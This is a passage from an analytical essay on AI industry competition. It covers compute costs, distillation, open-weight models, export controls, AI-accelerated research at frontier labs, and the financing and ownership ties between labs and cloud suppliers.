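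But the final training run is a small part of what a lab spends, and Epoch AI considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated. Renting computing power also doesn't reduce the budget a lab needs. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

Researchers carry know-how between labs. By 2023 the leading labs had mostly stopped publishing their methods, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) observed that improvements spread mainly when employees changed companies. California makes this easy by prohibiting non-compete agreements. tmychow contrasts this with trading firms, which can keep a departing employee out of the industry for three years. An AI researcher's knowledge is also easier to reuse elsewhere than a chip process engineer's, much of which concerns one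 company's machines and recipes.

However, higher pay draws many of these people towards the leaders. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Nobody seems to have measured how much computing a good hire can replace. The nearest evidence comes from other industries, where a firm's market value rises by an estimated 2–3 percent when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. That benefit seems unlikely to offset a tenfold gap.

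### Published methods and open weights

Sometimes a rival learns a lot just from knowing that something is possible. After DeepMind outlined AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, a small academic team built an imitation within seven months. It scored about 80 percent on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and used roughly half the computing. OpenAI's o1 was the first model trained to reason at length before answering, and several labs followed with their own within months. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only two weeks to do so.

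Copying still takes time. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader worked on something else. Leaders can also copy followers, particularly those that publish their work.

Open-weight models let a latecomer skip part of the training. GlobalFoundries needed a fab to use the process it licensed from Samsung, but anyone with rented computers can start improving a downloaded model the same day. aiproem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports one explanation of how Chinese labs keep up, which is that DeepSeek releases a strong base model and the others concentrate on post-training, the later stage that turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant. Western companies can do the same. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* notes that Thinking Machines could legally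 learn from Moonshot's open Kimi model when it made Inkling, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid using their models' outputs this way.

This route depends on developers continuing to release good open models. Moonshot released one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to scaling01. But Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and Meta has retreated from its earlier commitment to open models. Neither company can take back the models it has already released, so a new entrant can always start from the best open model so far.

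### How much distillation is worth

Distillation works even when the leader keeps its weights private, because the follower needs only the replies that the leader's model gives to its prompts. The follower can also use the leader's model to grade its own model's answers or write practice tasks.

A model can learn far more from replies that include the reasoning than from bare answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on outputs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On school arithmetic problems, the small model scored 1 percent before training, 3 percent after training on questions and answers alone, and 52–55 percent after training on worked solutions. The advantage was much smaller on harder mathematics, where the model scored 11 percent after training on answers alone and 12–16 percent after training on worked solutions.

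In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September, American government agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, and at the end of the month OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

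The accusers are competitors or a rival government, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that their disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI. The contribution probably varies by lab. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* expects so few exchanges to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's models, but describes Moonshot's and MiniMax's use as much broader. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that the founder of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted that progress would be slower.

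Epoch AI's estimate, the best available, is a low-confidence guess that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, but less than tenfold. Followers can get enough data, since about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The size of the model being trained, called the student, matters more. A 32-billion-parameter student of R1 scored 94 percent on a mathematics test and 62 percent on graduate-level science questions, close to R1's own 97 and 72. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 percent in mathematics but only 34 percent in science.

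Distillation also degrades badly as tasks get longer, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). When a student model makes a mistake its teacher never made, it has seen no example of how to recover, so one error leads to others. The large gains now come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks that a computer can check and learns from its own successes and failures. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) describes distilled data as mostly a starting point for reinforcement learning.

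The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. The two views are compatible if a lab distils first and then does its own reinforcement learning, but the lab then has to pay for the second stage.

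### Why falling costs do not close the gap

Better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Suppose that amount falls by two-thirds each year and the leader spends $1 billion on a training run today. A follower could match that model for about $333 million after one year and $111 million after two. If chips also get 25 percent cheaper each year, the two-year cost drops to about $62 million.

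Over time, more developers can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. But the same improvements let the leader get more performance for its money, which they call the performance effect. The next table adds a leader that triples its spending each year, with chip prices held constant.

| Year | Follower's cost to match the year-0 model | Leader's spending | Leader's run, measured in year-0 runs |
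|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion | 9 |
| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion | 81 |

If reaching the AI frontier costs $1 billion today, reaching that same level in two years will cost a ninth as much, about $111 million, while reaching the new frontier will cost about $9 billion. A follower with $111 million would then be two years behind. Old chip nodes also get cheaper, but a latecomer to chipmaking still needs a fab.

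The same reasoning gives a rough conversion from computing to months. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and on their original scale they fit

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b rises as algorithms improve and k averages 0.168. Tenfold more computing is then worth 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 points. The frontier rose by 0.55 points a year, so a lab with the leader's algorithms and a tenth of its computing would be about eight months behind. The three model families they used give values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which puts the lag between six and ten months. If distillation made the tenfold gap behave like a threefold one, the lag would shrink to about four months.

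The best Chinese models trail the frontier by a measured average of seven months, which fits this range. Chinese labs differ from the leaders in more than computing power, so this doesn't prove the explanation, but it suggests that a lab with a tenth of the computing power can stay within a year of the frontier without special ingenuity.

### How fast do costs fall?

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Later estimates vary widely. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) bases its estimate on the length of tasks that models can complete, and includes post-training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 50-fold. The highest estimate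 is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* give lower estimates based on small-scale training experiments.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed | Cost of a $1 billion run after two years |
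|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.6-fold | $406 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | $227 million |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8-fold | $125 million |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | $82 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | $28 million |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | $10 million |
| MIRI | 60-fold | $0.3 million |

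The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues follow models at the frontier and exclude distilled ones, while MIRI looks at models that set a new low for the computing used to reach a given level of capability. A follower benefits from distillation and better post-training, so its costs probably fall faster than the frontier estimates imply. But the 60-fold rate relies on a line fitted to a few models at each level, and on scores from benchmarks that developers can train for.

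A bigger complication is that the rate may depend on how much computing a lab has. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM, and measured how much computing each needed to reach the same accuracy. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. They extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, which was typical of notable models in 2023 but far below the largest, and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data accounted for 88 percent of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more as training runs get larger.

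By their figures, the total gain roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. A lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would therefore have gained about half as much from the same innovations, while a university group many orders of magnitude smaller would have gained very little. A small lab may also fail to recognise a good idea, because it looks unimpressive until someone tests it at scale. This kind of progress helps Moonshot or Meta much more than it helps a start-up with a few million dollars.

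*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the evidence for such a bias towards scale as conclusive. Epoch AI is more cautious because an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³ FLOP, 100,000 times larger. The 2024 study found the effect negligible in data on published models, and Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for it.

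Better data may matter more than better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined the public training recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the computing needed 12-fold, while the newest recipe cut it 3.7-fold. Those collections are free to download, so small labs got the improvement too. The experiment is weaker evidence about the frontier, where models are large enough to tolerate worse text and much of the best data is private.

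### Do small budgets converge with large ones?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if they go on outspending everyone. Their measure is loss, the average error a model makes in predicting the next token. Loss falls with training compute C as

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where 1.7 is the error that no amount of computing can remove. Each doubling of C removes about a tenth of the rest, so the improvements keep getting smaller.

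"Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" compares a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000 with a leader that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending 3.57-fold a year. Each year, both get 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and their algorithms become 2.8 times as efficient. The leader's advantage in loss, a measure of prediction error, peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years. After ten years, the leader is spending $336 million, but its advantage has fallen to 0.09 because both models are approaching the same limit.

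This result assumes that both developers have the same algorithms and data, that improvements continue at a steady rate, and that both models learn from the same fixed body of text. With an older estimate of how loss falls as computing increases, the peak comes after about ten years. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure that the argument holds for reinforcement learning, where a model can go beyond imitating human text. Their evidence is also mixed. Among models that cost about the same to run, the best had come close to the overall leader on a test of general knowledge. But when they compared models by size, as a rough guide to training cost, the gap was steady or growing.

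Models may also differ more in ability than a small difference in loss suggests. In the formula fitted by Ho and colleagues, capability rises with the logarithm of computing and has no upper limit, and the gap between the same two developers would widen by 0.21 points every year on their index. The index doesn't level off as loss does because it measures performance on tests, including new ones that become useful only once models improve. Customers pay for completed tasks, not low loss, so the index is probably the better guide to competition at the frontier.

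Small differences in accuracy add up over long tasks. A model that gets 98 percent of steps right completes a 100-step task without error 13 percent of the time, while one that gets 99 percent right does so 37 percent of the time. Pilz and colleagues add that a slight advantage over an opponent can be worth a great deal in direct contests such as trading or litigation. They expect followers to catch up where extra ability soon stops being useful, as it did in reading handwritten digits.

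Prices support the same conclusion. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that in October 2026 customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, paid an average of $0.52 per million tokens for closed models, 6.2 times the $0.084 they paid for open ones. In January the ratio was 4.3. Closed models handled only three in ten paid tokens but took 72 percent of the spending. The comparison is rough, because buyers may use open models for simpler work, but it shows that the best models' lead of a few months still brings in most of the money, even though cheaper models have taken over most of the volume.

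### What the leaders keep to themselves

OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 four years later. Labs now also restrict what information users can get from their models. In the original form of distillation, a student model learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the token it chooses. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports that frontier providers are withdrawing access to these probabilities, which also makes the models harder for outside researchers to study.

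Anthropic has built systems that detect suspicious patterns of use, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning, and is working on ways to make its outputs less useful for training. Enforcement is difficult. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. A lab could protect itself better by offering its best model only to selected customers, but it would lose sales.

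Private data is harder to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments, according to Epoch AI. These environments are simulated workplaces or software projects where a model practises tasks and receives a score. A follower can distil the finished model's behaviour but doesn't get the environment, so it can't use it to continue the training. Large companies have an advantage in data whether or not they lead in AI. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* explains that independent Chinese labs distil because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use records from those companies' other businesses.

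### Export controls and Chinese computing power

American export controls limit the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the one input that a follower cannot copy. They do not cover papers or open weights. Chinese labs can partly get around the controls by renting chips through cloud services, smuggling them, or using less advanced chips made in China.

It is unclear how much computing power Chinese labs have lost to the export controls. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between the best-funded American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, and guesses that the gap in total computing has hardly changed. A lack of money may also explain the gap, because Chinese AI companies earn so much less than OpenAI and Anthropic that they could not match the leaders' spending even with unrestricted access to chips.

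The controls may matter more from now on. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier models has grown fivefold a year. If Chinese labs could only triple theirs each year, the formula of Ho and colleagues implies that they would fall about two months further behind annually. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building very large data centres while China is still short of chips. Z.ai's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

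Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that distillation weakens them but does not make them useless, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. In the longer term, the outcome depends on Chinese chipmaking. A Chinese lab can copy a new training method within months, but China's chipmakers have to catch up more slowly, by building fabs and improving yields one node at a time.

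## Will AI that does AI research make the leaders harder to catch?

Followers stay within months of the frontier largely by copying methods and by buying or downloading tools. This would get harder if the leaders' most useful research tool were a model that nobody else had. AI models already do part of the work of building their successors, especially the programming. A lab with a better internal model than its rivals makes faster progress on the next version, which speeds up its research again. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop". A lab that keeps its best model private for a time benefits from it before its rivals can.

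Korinek and Vipra argue that the leader pulls away only as long as further progress does not become harder too fast. If that condition holds, one lab could get far enough ahead to dominate the market. In the extreme case, where a model improves itself without human help, they expect a large monopoly.

Chipmaking had a feedback loop too, since engineers designed each generation of chips on computers that used the previous one. But chipmakers sold their best chips to almost anyone, including their rivals' engineers, because only large sales could pay for a fab. Korinek and Vipra note that Nvidia supplied all the leading AI developers at once. An AI lab gives up less by waiting to sell a new model, because it can use the model in its own research for a few months first. Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop by using its models to develop better ones, according to Mowshowitz, and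 the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals otherwise.

### How much of the research AI already does

Most of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that labs publish how much of their research and development AI performs. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by the company's own estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models, which may misjudge how much the people contributed.

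The share of code is much higher. According to Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing, Claude made over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September (LeMagIT, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*, 2026).

Code counts overstate the effect on research, however. Kwa (2026), of METR, started from an earlier figure: in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with the other half. A standard economic formula then gives

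researcher output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times the old level.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a suggestion that

research speed = (researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, multiplying researcher output by 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. AI may also write more lines of code than a person would for the same job. Kwa's rough estimate of this effect, from a small study in early 2025, reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. The same two formulas then show research becoming 1.5 times as fast.

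Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than coding. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. Human researchers probably choose worse than usual at such points, so the test does not show that Claude has better judgement in general.

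### The speed-up at one lab

The best measurement of overall speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

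Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other labs tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), so progress on messier work may be slower.

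METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Readers cannot check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If it is right, rivals could still gain a good deal from learning how Anthropic works.

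In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, which is roughly the normal pace plus 80 percent of the increase. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from their group, the AI Futures Project, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 below 4 percent. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

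Anthropic's own estimates rose over the same months. In August it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). By late September it estimated that its research was at least 1.5 times as fast, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

All these figures compare Anthropic with its own past. They do not show that it is pulling away from other labs, which also use AI in their research.

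### What a faster leader does to the lead

Suppose two labs have been advancing at the same pace, one six months behind the other. On 1 January the leader's research becomes 1.5 times as fast and stays that fast all year. In those 12 months the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 18 months at the old pace. Counting its head start, it ends the year ahead of where the follower began by 24 months of progress at the old pace.

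If the leader releases its tools immediately and they help the follower just as much, the follower makes 18 months of progress and the gap is still six months of ordinary progress. The leader now makes that much progress in four months, so the follower is only four months behind in calendar time. If the follower never gets comparable tools, it makes 12 months of progress and the gap doubles. The table also shows two cases in between.

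| When the follower speeds up | Follower's progress in the year | Gap in months of ordinary progress | Months behind by the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with the leader's tools | 18 | 6 | 4 |
| After three months, when the leader releases its tools | 16.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| After six months, with a model of its own | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Not at all | 12 | 12 | 8 |

In the third case, the follower gets no help from the leader's tools. It reaches the leader's January level in July, and its own model then speeds up its research by as much as the leader's did. It repeats the leader's path six months later, so the feedback loop alone doesn't lengthen the delay. But a six-month delay now leaves the follower further behind in ability, because the leader gets more done in that time. If each new model sped up research further, the difference in ability could keep growing while the follower stayed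 six months behind.

The delay itself will grow only if the follower benefits less than the leader did from a model of the same quality. A shortage of computing power could cause this.

### Computing power for experiments

A lab that uses thousands of AI systems as researchers still needs chips to test their ideas. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, computing power is the only limit on the pace of progress, according to The Decoder.

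The formula Kwa cites suggests that a follower with equally productive researchers and a tenth of the leader's computing power would do research at roughly 35 percent of the leader's speed. To match the leader, its researchers would have to be about 6.6 times as productive. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the lab with more computing power can run more of them. If AI did all the research and its output grew in proportion to the chips it ran on, the follower would work at a tenth of the leader's speed.

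The Chinese labs do much better than that today because they don't have to discover everything themselves. The estimate that a lab with a tenth of the computing power would be about eight months behind assumed that the lab had the leader's algorithms. That assumption becomes less likely to hold if AI finds more of the improvements inside the leading labs and fewer researchers know them well enough to take them elsewhere.

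Automated researchers with a small budget for experiments could also miss ideas that help only at large scale. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) gives as examples the Transformer and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

Computing power may become more concentrated. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Patel (2026) argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years because they earn more from it and can outbid other users. Patel and the guest, the chip analyst Dylan Patel, could not settle whether anything would counteract this centralisation.

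The same limit also holds back the leader. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms, so the algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If experiments matter as much as labour, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research is faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. By this estimate, a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles progress, so the leader's advantage is much smaller than its use of AI would suggest.

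### If progress gets harder

Cotra's last step is relevant to Korinek and Vipra's condition. Before AI contributed much, labs kept up their pace by hiring more people and buying more chips as ideas became harder to find. The number of people is still growing at about the old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to maintain the new pace. A follower has an easier task, because it works on problems the leader has already solved and can copy some of the answers.

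Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower progress. In a November 2026 conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil discussed whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data. Each improvement would have to speed up research enough to produce the next, many times over. Erdil considers the evidence too weak for much confidence and gives this feedback loop a 10–20 percent chance over the next three years. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance of the feedback loop above 50 percent and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly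 more likely than not in 2027.

On Erdil's view, AI cannot improve much without more chips, so the labs that can buy the most chips keep their advantage, but that advantage grows no faster than their computing power. A small head start in software could become decisive only if Kokotajlo is right.

### Buying, copying and stealing the tools

Followers can already buy access to released models, which puts them close to the first two rows of the table. But a purchased model may help them less than it helps its maker. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, stresses that labs run their models with far more computing power than outside users do.

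Theft could shorten a private lead too. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American lab soon trained an AI that could replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model. A stolen model would still need chips to run on, so theft would most help a follower that already had plenty of them.

### The gap to watch

Comparing the leader's best internal model with the best model any follower can use, on the same date and the same tests, would settle the question. Public scores can miss a growing lead. Mowshowitz argues that the results for released models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

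Measuring the gap only in months would also give a late warning. In the last row of the table, the follower stays six months behind until July, because until then it is passing levels that the leader reached before speeding up. By December the delay has grown by two months, less than the margin of error on some companies' index scores. If ordinary progress is 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the gap in points doubles from 7 to 14 over the same period, which would be much easier to see.

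The gap in points and the delay in months would together show which case applies. If the gap stayed near 7 points while the leaders' internal progress remained fast, their tools or ideas would be spreading. If the gap grew but the delay stayed at six months, followers would be making the same progress as the leaders six months later. If the delay grew towards a year, counting unreleased models on both sides, the leaders would be getting harder to catch.

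Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company with access comparable to its own risk teams'. To measure the gap between leaders and followers, these evaluators would need to publish scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, and at least one follower would have to let evaluators do the same for its own.

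## Who will own and finance the labs?

A trailing lab can match the leaders' research only if someone pays for its computers. Chip designers once had to pay for fabs in a similar way, until foundries took on that cost. The number of designers then grew from dozens to thousands, while the number of leading-edge manufacturers fell to three. If some part of the AI industry takes on the cost of computers for labs, many labs could survive by relying on a few suppliers. But if those suppliers own labs or favour their own, the supplier and lab businesses could merge.

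### Which part of the AI industry is the foundry?

Cloud companies are the obvious candidates. They rent computers by the hour to many customers, much as a foundry sells wafers to many chip designers, and they spare a lab the $38 billion upfront cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. But a chip designer that used a foundry still had to pay for the design, which Gartner estimated at about $270 million for an advanced chip. A lab's equivalent expense is research compute, roughly $17 billion for Anthropic and $30 billion for OpenAI in 2026. That is 60 to 110 times as much, and it recurs every year, so even clouds that favoured no lab over another could not support thousands of frontier labs.

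The labs could also be compared to chip foundries. Many companies build products on models they did not train and pay the labs by the token, as chip designers pay foundries by the wafer. *AI's Three-Body Problem* (Gupta, 2026) treats these application companies as a third force in the industry, alongside the leading American labs and China's open-weight models. Under this comparison, the number of AI companies could keep growing even if the number of labs fell to three.

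Neither AI labs nor cloud companies match TSMC completely, because TSMC does not compete with its customers. It sells no chips of its own design, so Nvidia and AMD can both trust it with their plans. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, sell coding agents that compete with products built on their models, and some cloud companies have their own labs, which compete with the labs they supply.

### How the ties have grown since 2024

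In *On Labs and Fabs*, Aguirre (2024) mapped 300 relationships among 25 companies, from lithography machine makers to AI labs. Companies had expanded within their own markets mostly by growing, not by buying competitors. Labs and cloud companies had formed many partnerships. Korinek and Vipra (2024) list Microsoft as OpenAI's only investor among the large technology companies, and Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Salesforce and Zoom as investors in Anthropic.

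OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced investments of $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Amazon was already a large investor in Anthropic, so the deal made it a part-owner of both leading labs.

The table shows the labs' main financial ties in late 2026. The figures for Anthropic's minimum payments come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), and those for its investors come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Pritchard's *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (2026) gives Microsoft's share of OpenAI, and Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* gives Amazon's share, citing the Financial Times.

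| Company | Stakes in labs | Computing contracts with labs | AI chips | Own lab within a year of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic, with an option to buy $10 billion more | Anthropic, at least $121.3 billion | Designs its own | Yes |
| Amazon | Anthropic ($18 billion invested); OpenAI (about 5%) | Anthropic, at least $110 billion; also OpenAI | Designs its own | No |
| Microsoft | OpenAI (27%) | OpenAI, $250 billion; Anthropic, at least $44.9 billion | Designs its own | No |
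| Nvidia | OpenAI ($30 billion invested) | Mainly sells chips | Designs them for others | No |
| SpaceX | Owns xAI | Anthropic, up to $120.5 billion | Plans to make them at Terafab | Yes |

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), the source for OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, adds up signed contracts for AI computing. OpenAI accounts for $730.4 billion of the total and Anthropic for $671.5 billion. Microsoft and Meta come next with about $70 billion and $65 billion, leaving roughly $30 billion for all other buyers. The tally counts contracts at their maximum value and excludes data centres that companies build for themselves, but it still shows how much future capacity two labs have reserved.

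### Neutral suppliers or owners?

Cloud companies sell to their rivals. Google has its own frontier lab, yet Anthropic's largest minimum purchase commitment is to Google. SpaceX earns more than $2 billion a month by leasing out two data centres, according to Gryc (2026) in *Commodification of Intelligence*. Gryc argues that data centres full of similar Nvidia chips are nearly interchangeable, so an owner that can't use one can lease it to a company that can. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so losing one would hurt it but not shut it down.

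New suppliers can enter too. Gryc describes deals in which Nvidia invests in a young data-centre company, sells it chips and promises to buy any computing the company cannot use. The promise reassures lenders, much as an oil trader's promise to buy a new well's output does. Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia's money returns to it as chip sales, but the deals also create suppliers that have no lab to favour.

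Large stakes in the labs bring less control than their size suggests. According to Pritchard, Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI than the non-profit OpenAI Foundation does, but only the foundation appoints the board. At Anthropic, "strategic business partners" hold most of a special class of non-voting shares, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An independent trust elects most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amazon's contract also caps its stake in Anthropic at 12 percent.

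Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, suspects that large technology companies avoid controlling stakes in AI labs only because such stakes would attract regulators. Siegler also describes their investments as hedges against the failure of their own AI work. Such a hedge pays off only if the lab stays competitive, so the companies have a reason to keep more labs in business.

But a supplier can influence a lab without holding votes. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, and Amazon's funding also depends on milestones. Cloud companies also control much of the labs' access to customers. Their marketplaces, where businesses buy software along with computing, supplied 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. A cloud company could promote its own model there, or give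 its own lab priority when chips are short. TSMC doesn't have this conflict of interest because it doesn't sell chips of its own.

Anthropic's minimum-spending contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also hard to leave. AIStockWire reports that Anthropic can end a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the problem, and can drop any part of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft fails to deliver. Otherwise, Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the computers.

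Smaller labs have less protection. Three US senators, Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), asked the antitrust authorities to act on "reverse acqui-hiring", meaning deals to hire a start-up's staff, such as Microsoft's with Inflection AI.

Cloud providers already work much like foundries for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the two labs buy enough computing that suppliers compete for their business. A smaller lab has to find capacity after the two largest buyers have reserved theirs, and the companies most likely to rescue it are those that want its staff. So far these ties have not reduced the number of independent frontier labs. They would if a supplier withheld computing from a rival or took over a lab that could not pay.

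### Four possible markets

The number of labs also depends on how customers choose between models. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026), by a fellow at Mozilla, sets out four scenarios based on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz's summary does not give the number of labs in each scenario, so the last column of this table is an inference from the free-entry formula.

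| Scenario | Interchangeable models | Capital needed | Where the advantage lies | Likely number of labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Applications and distribution | Many, with thin margins |
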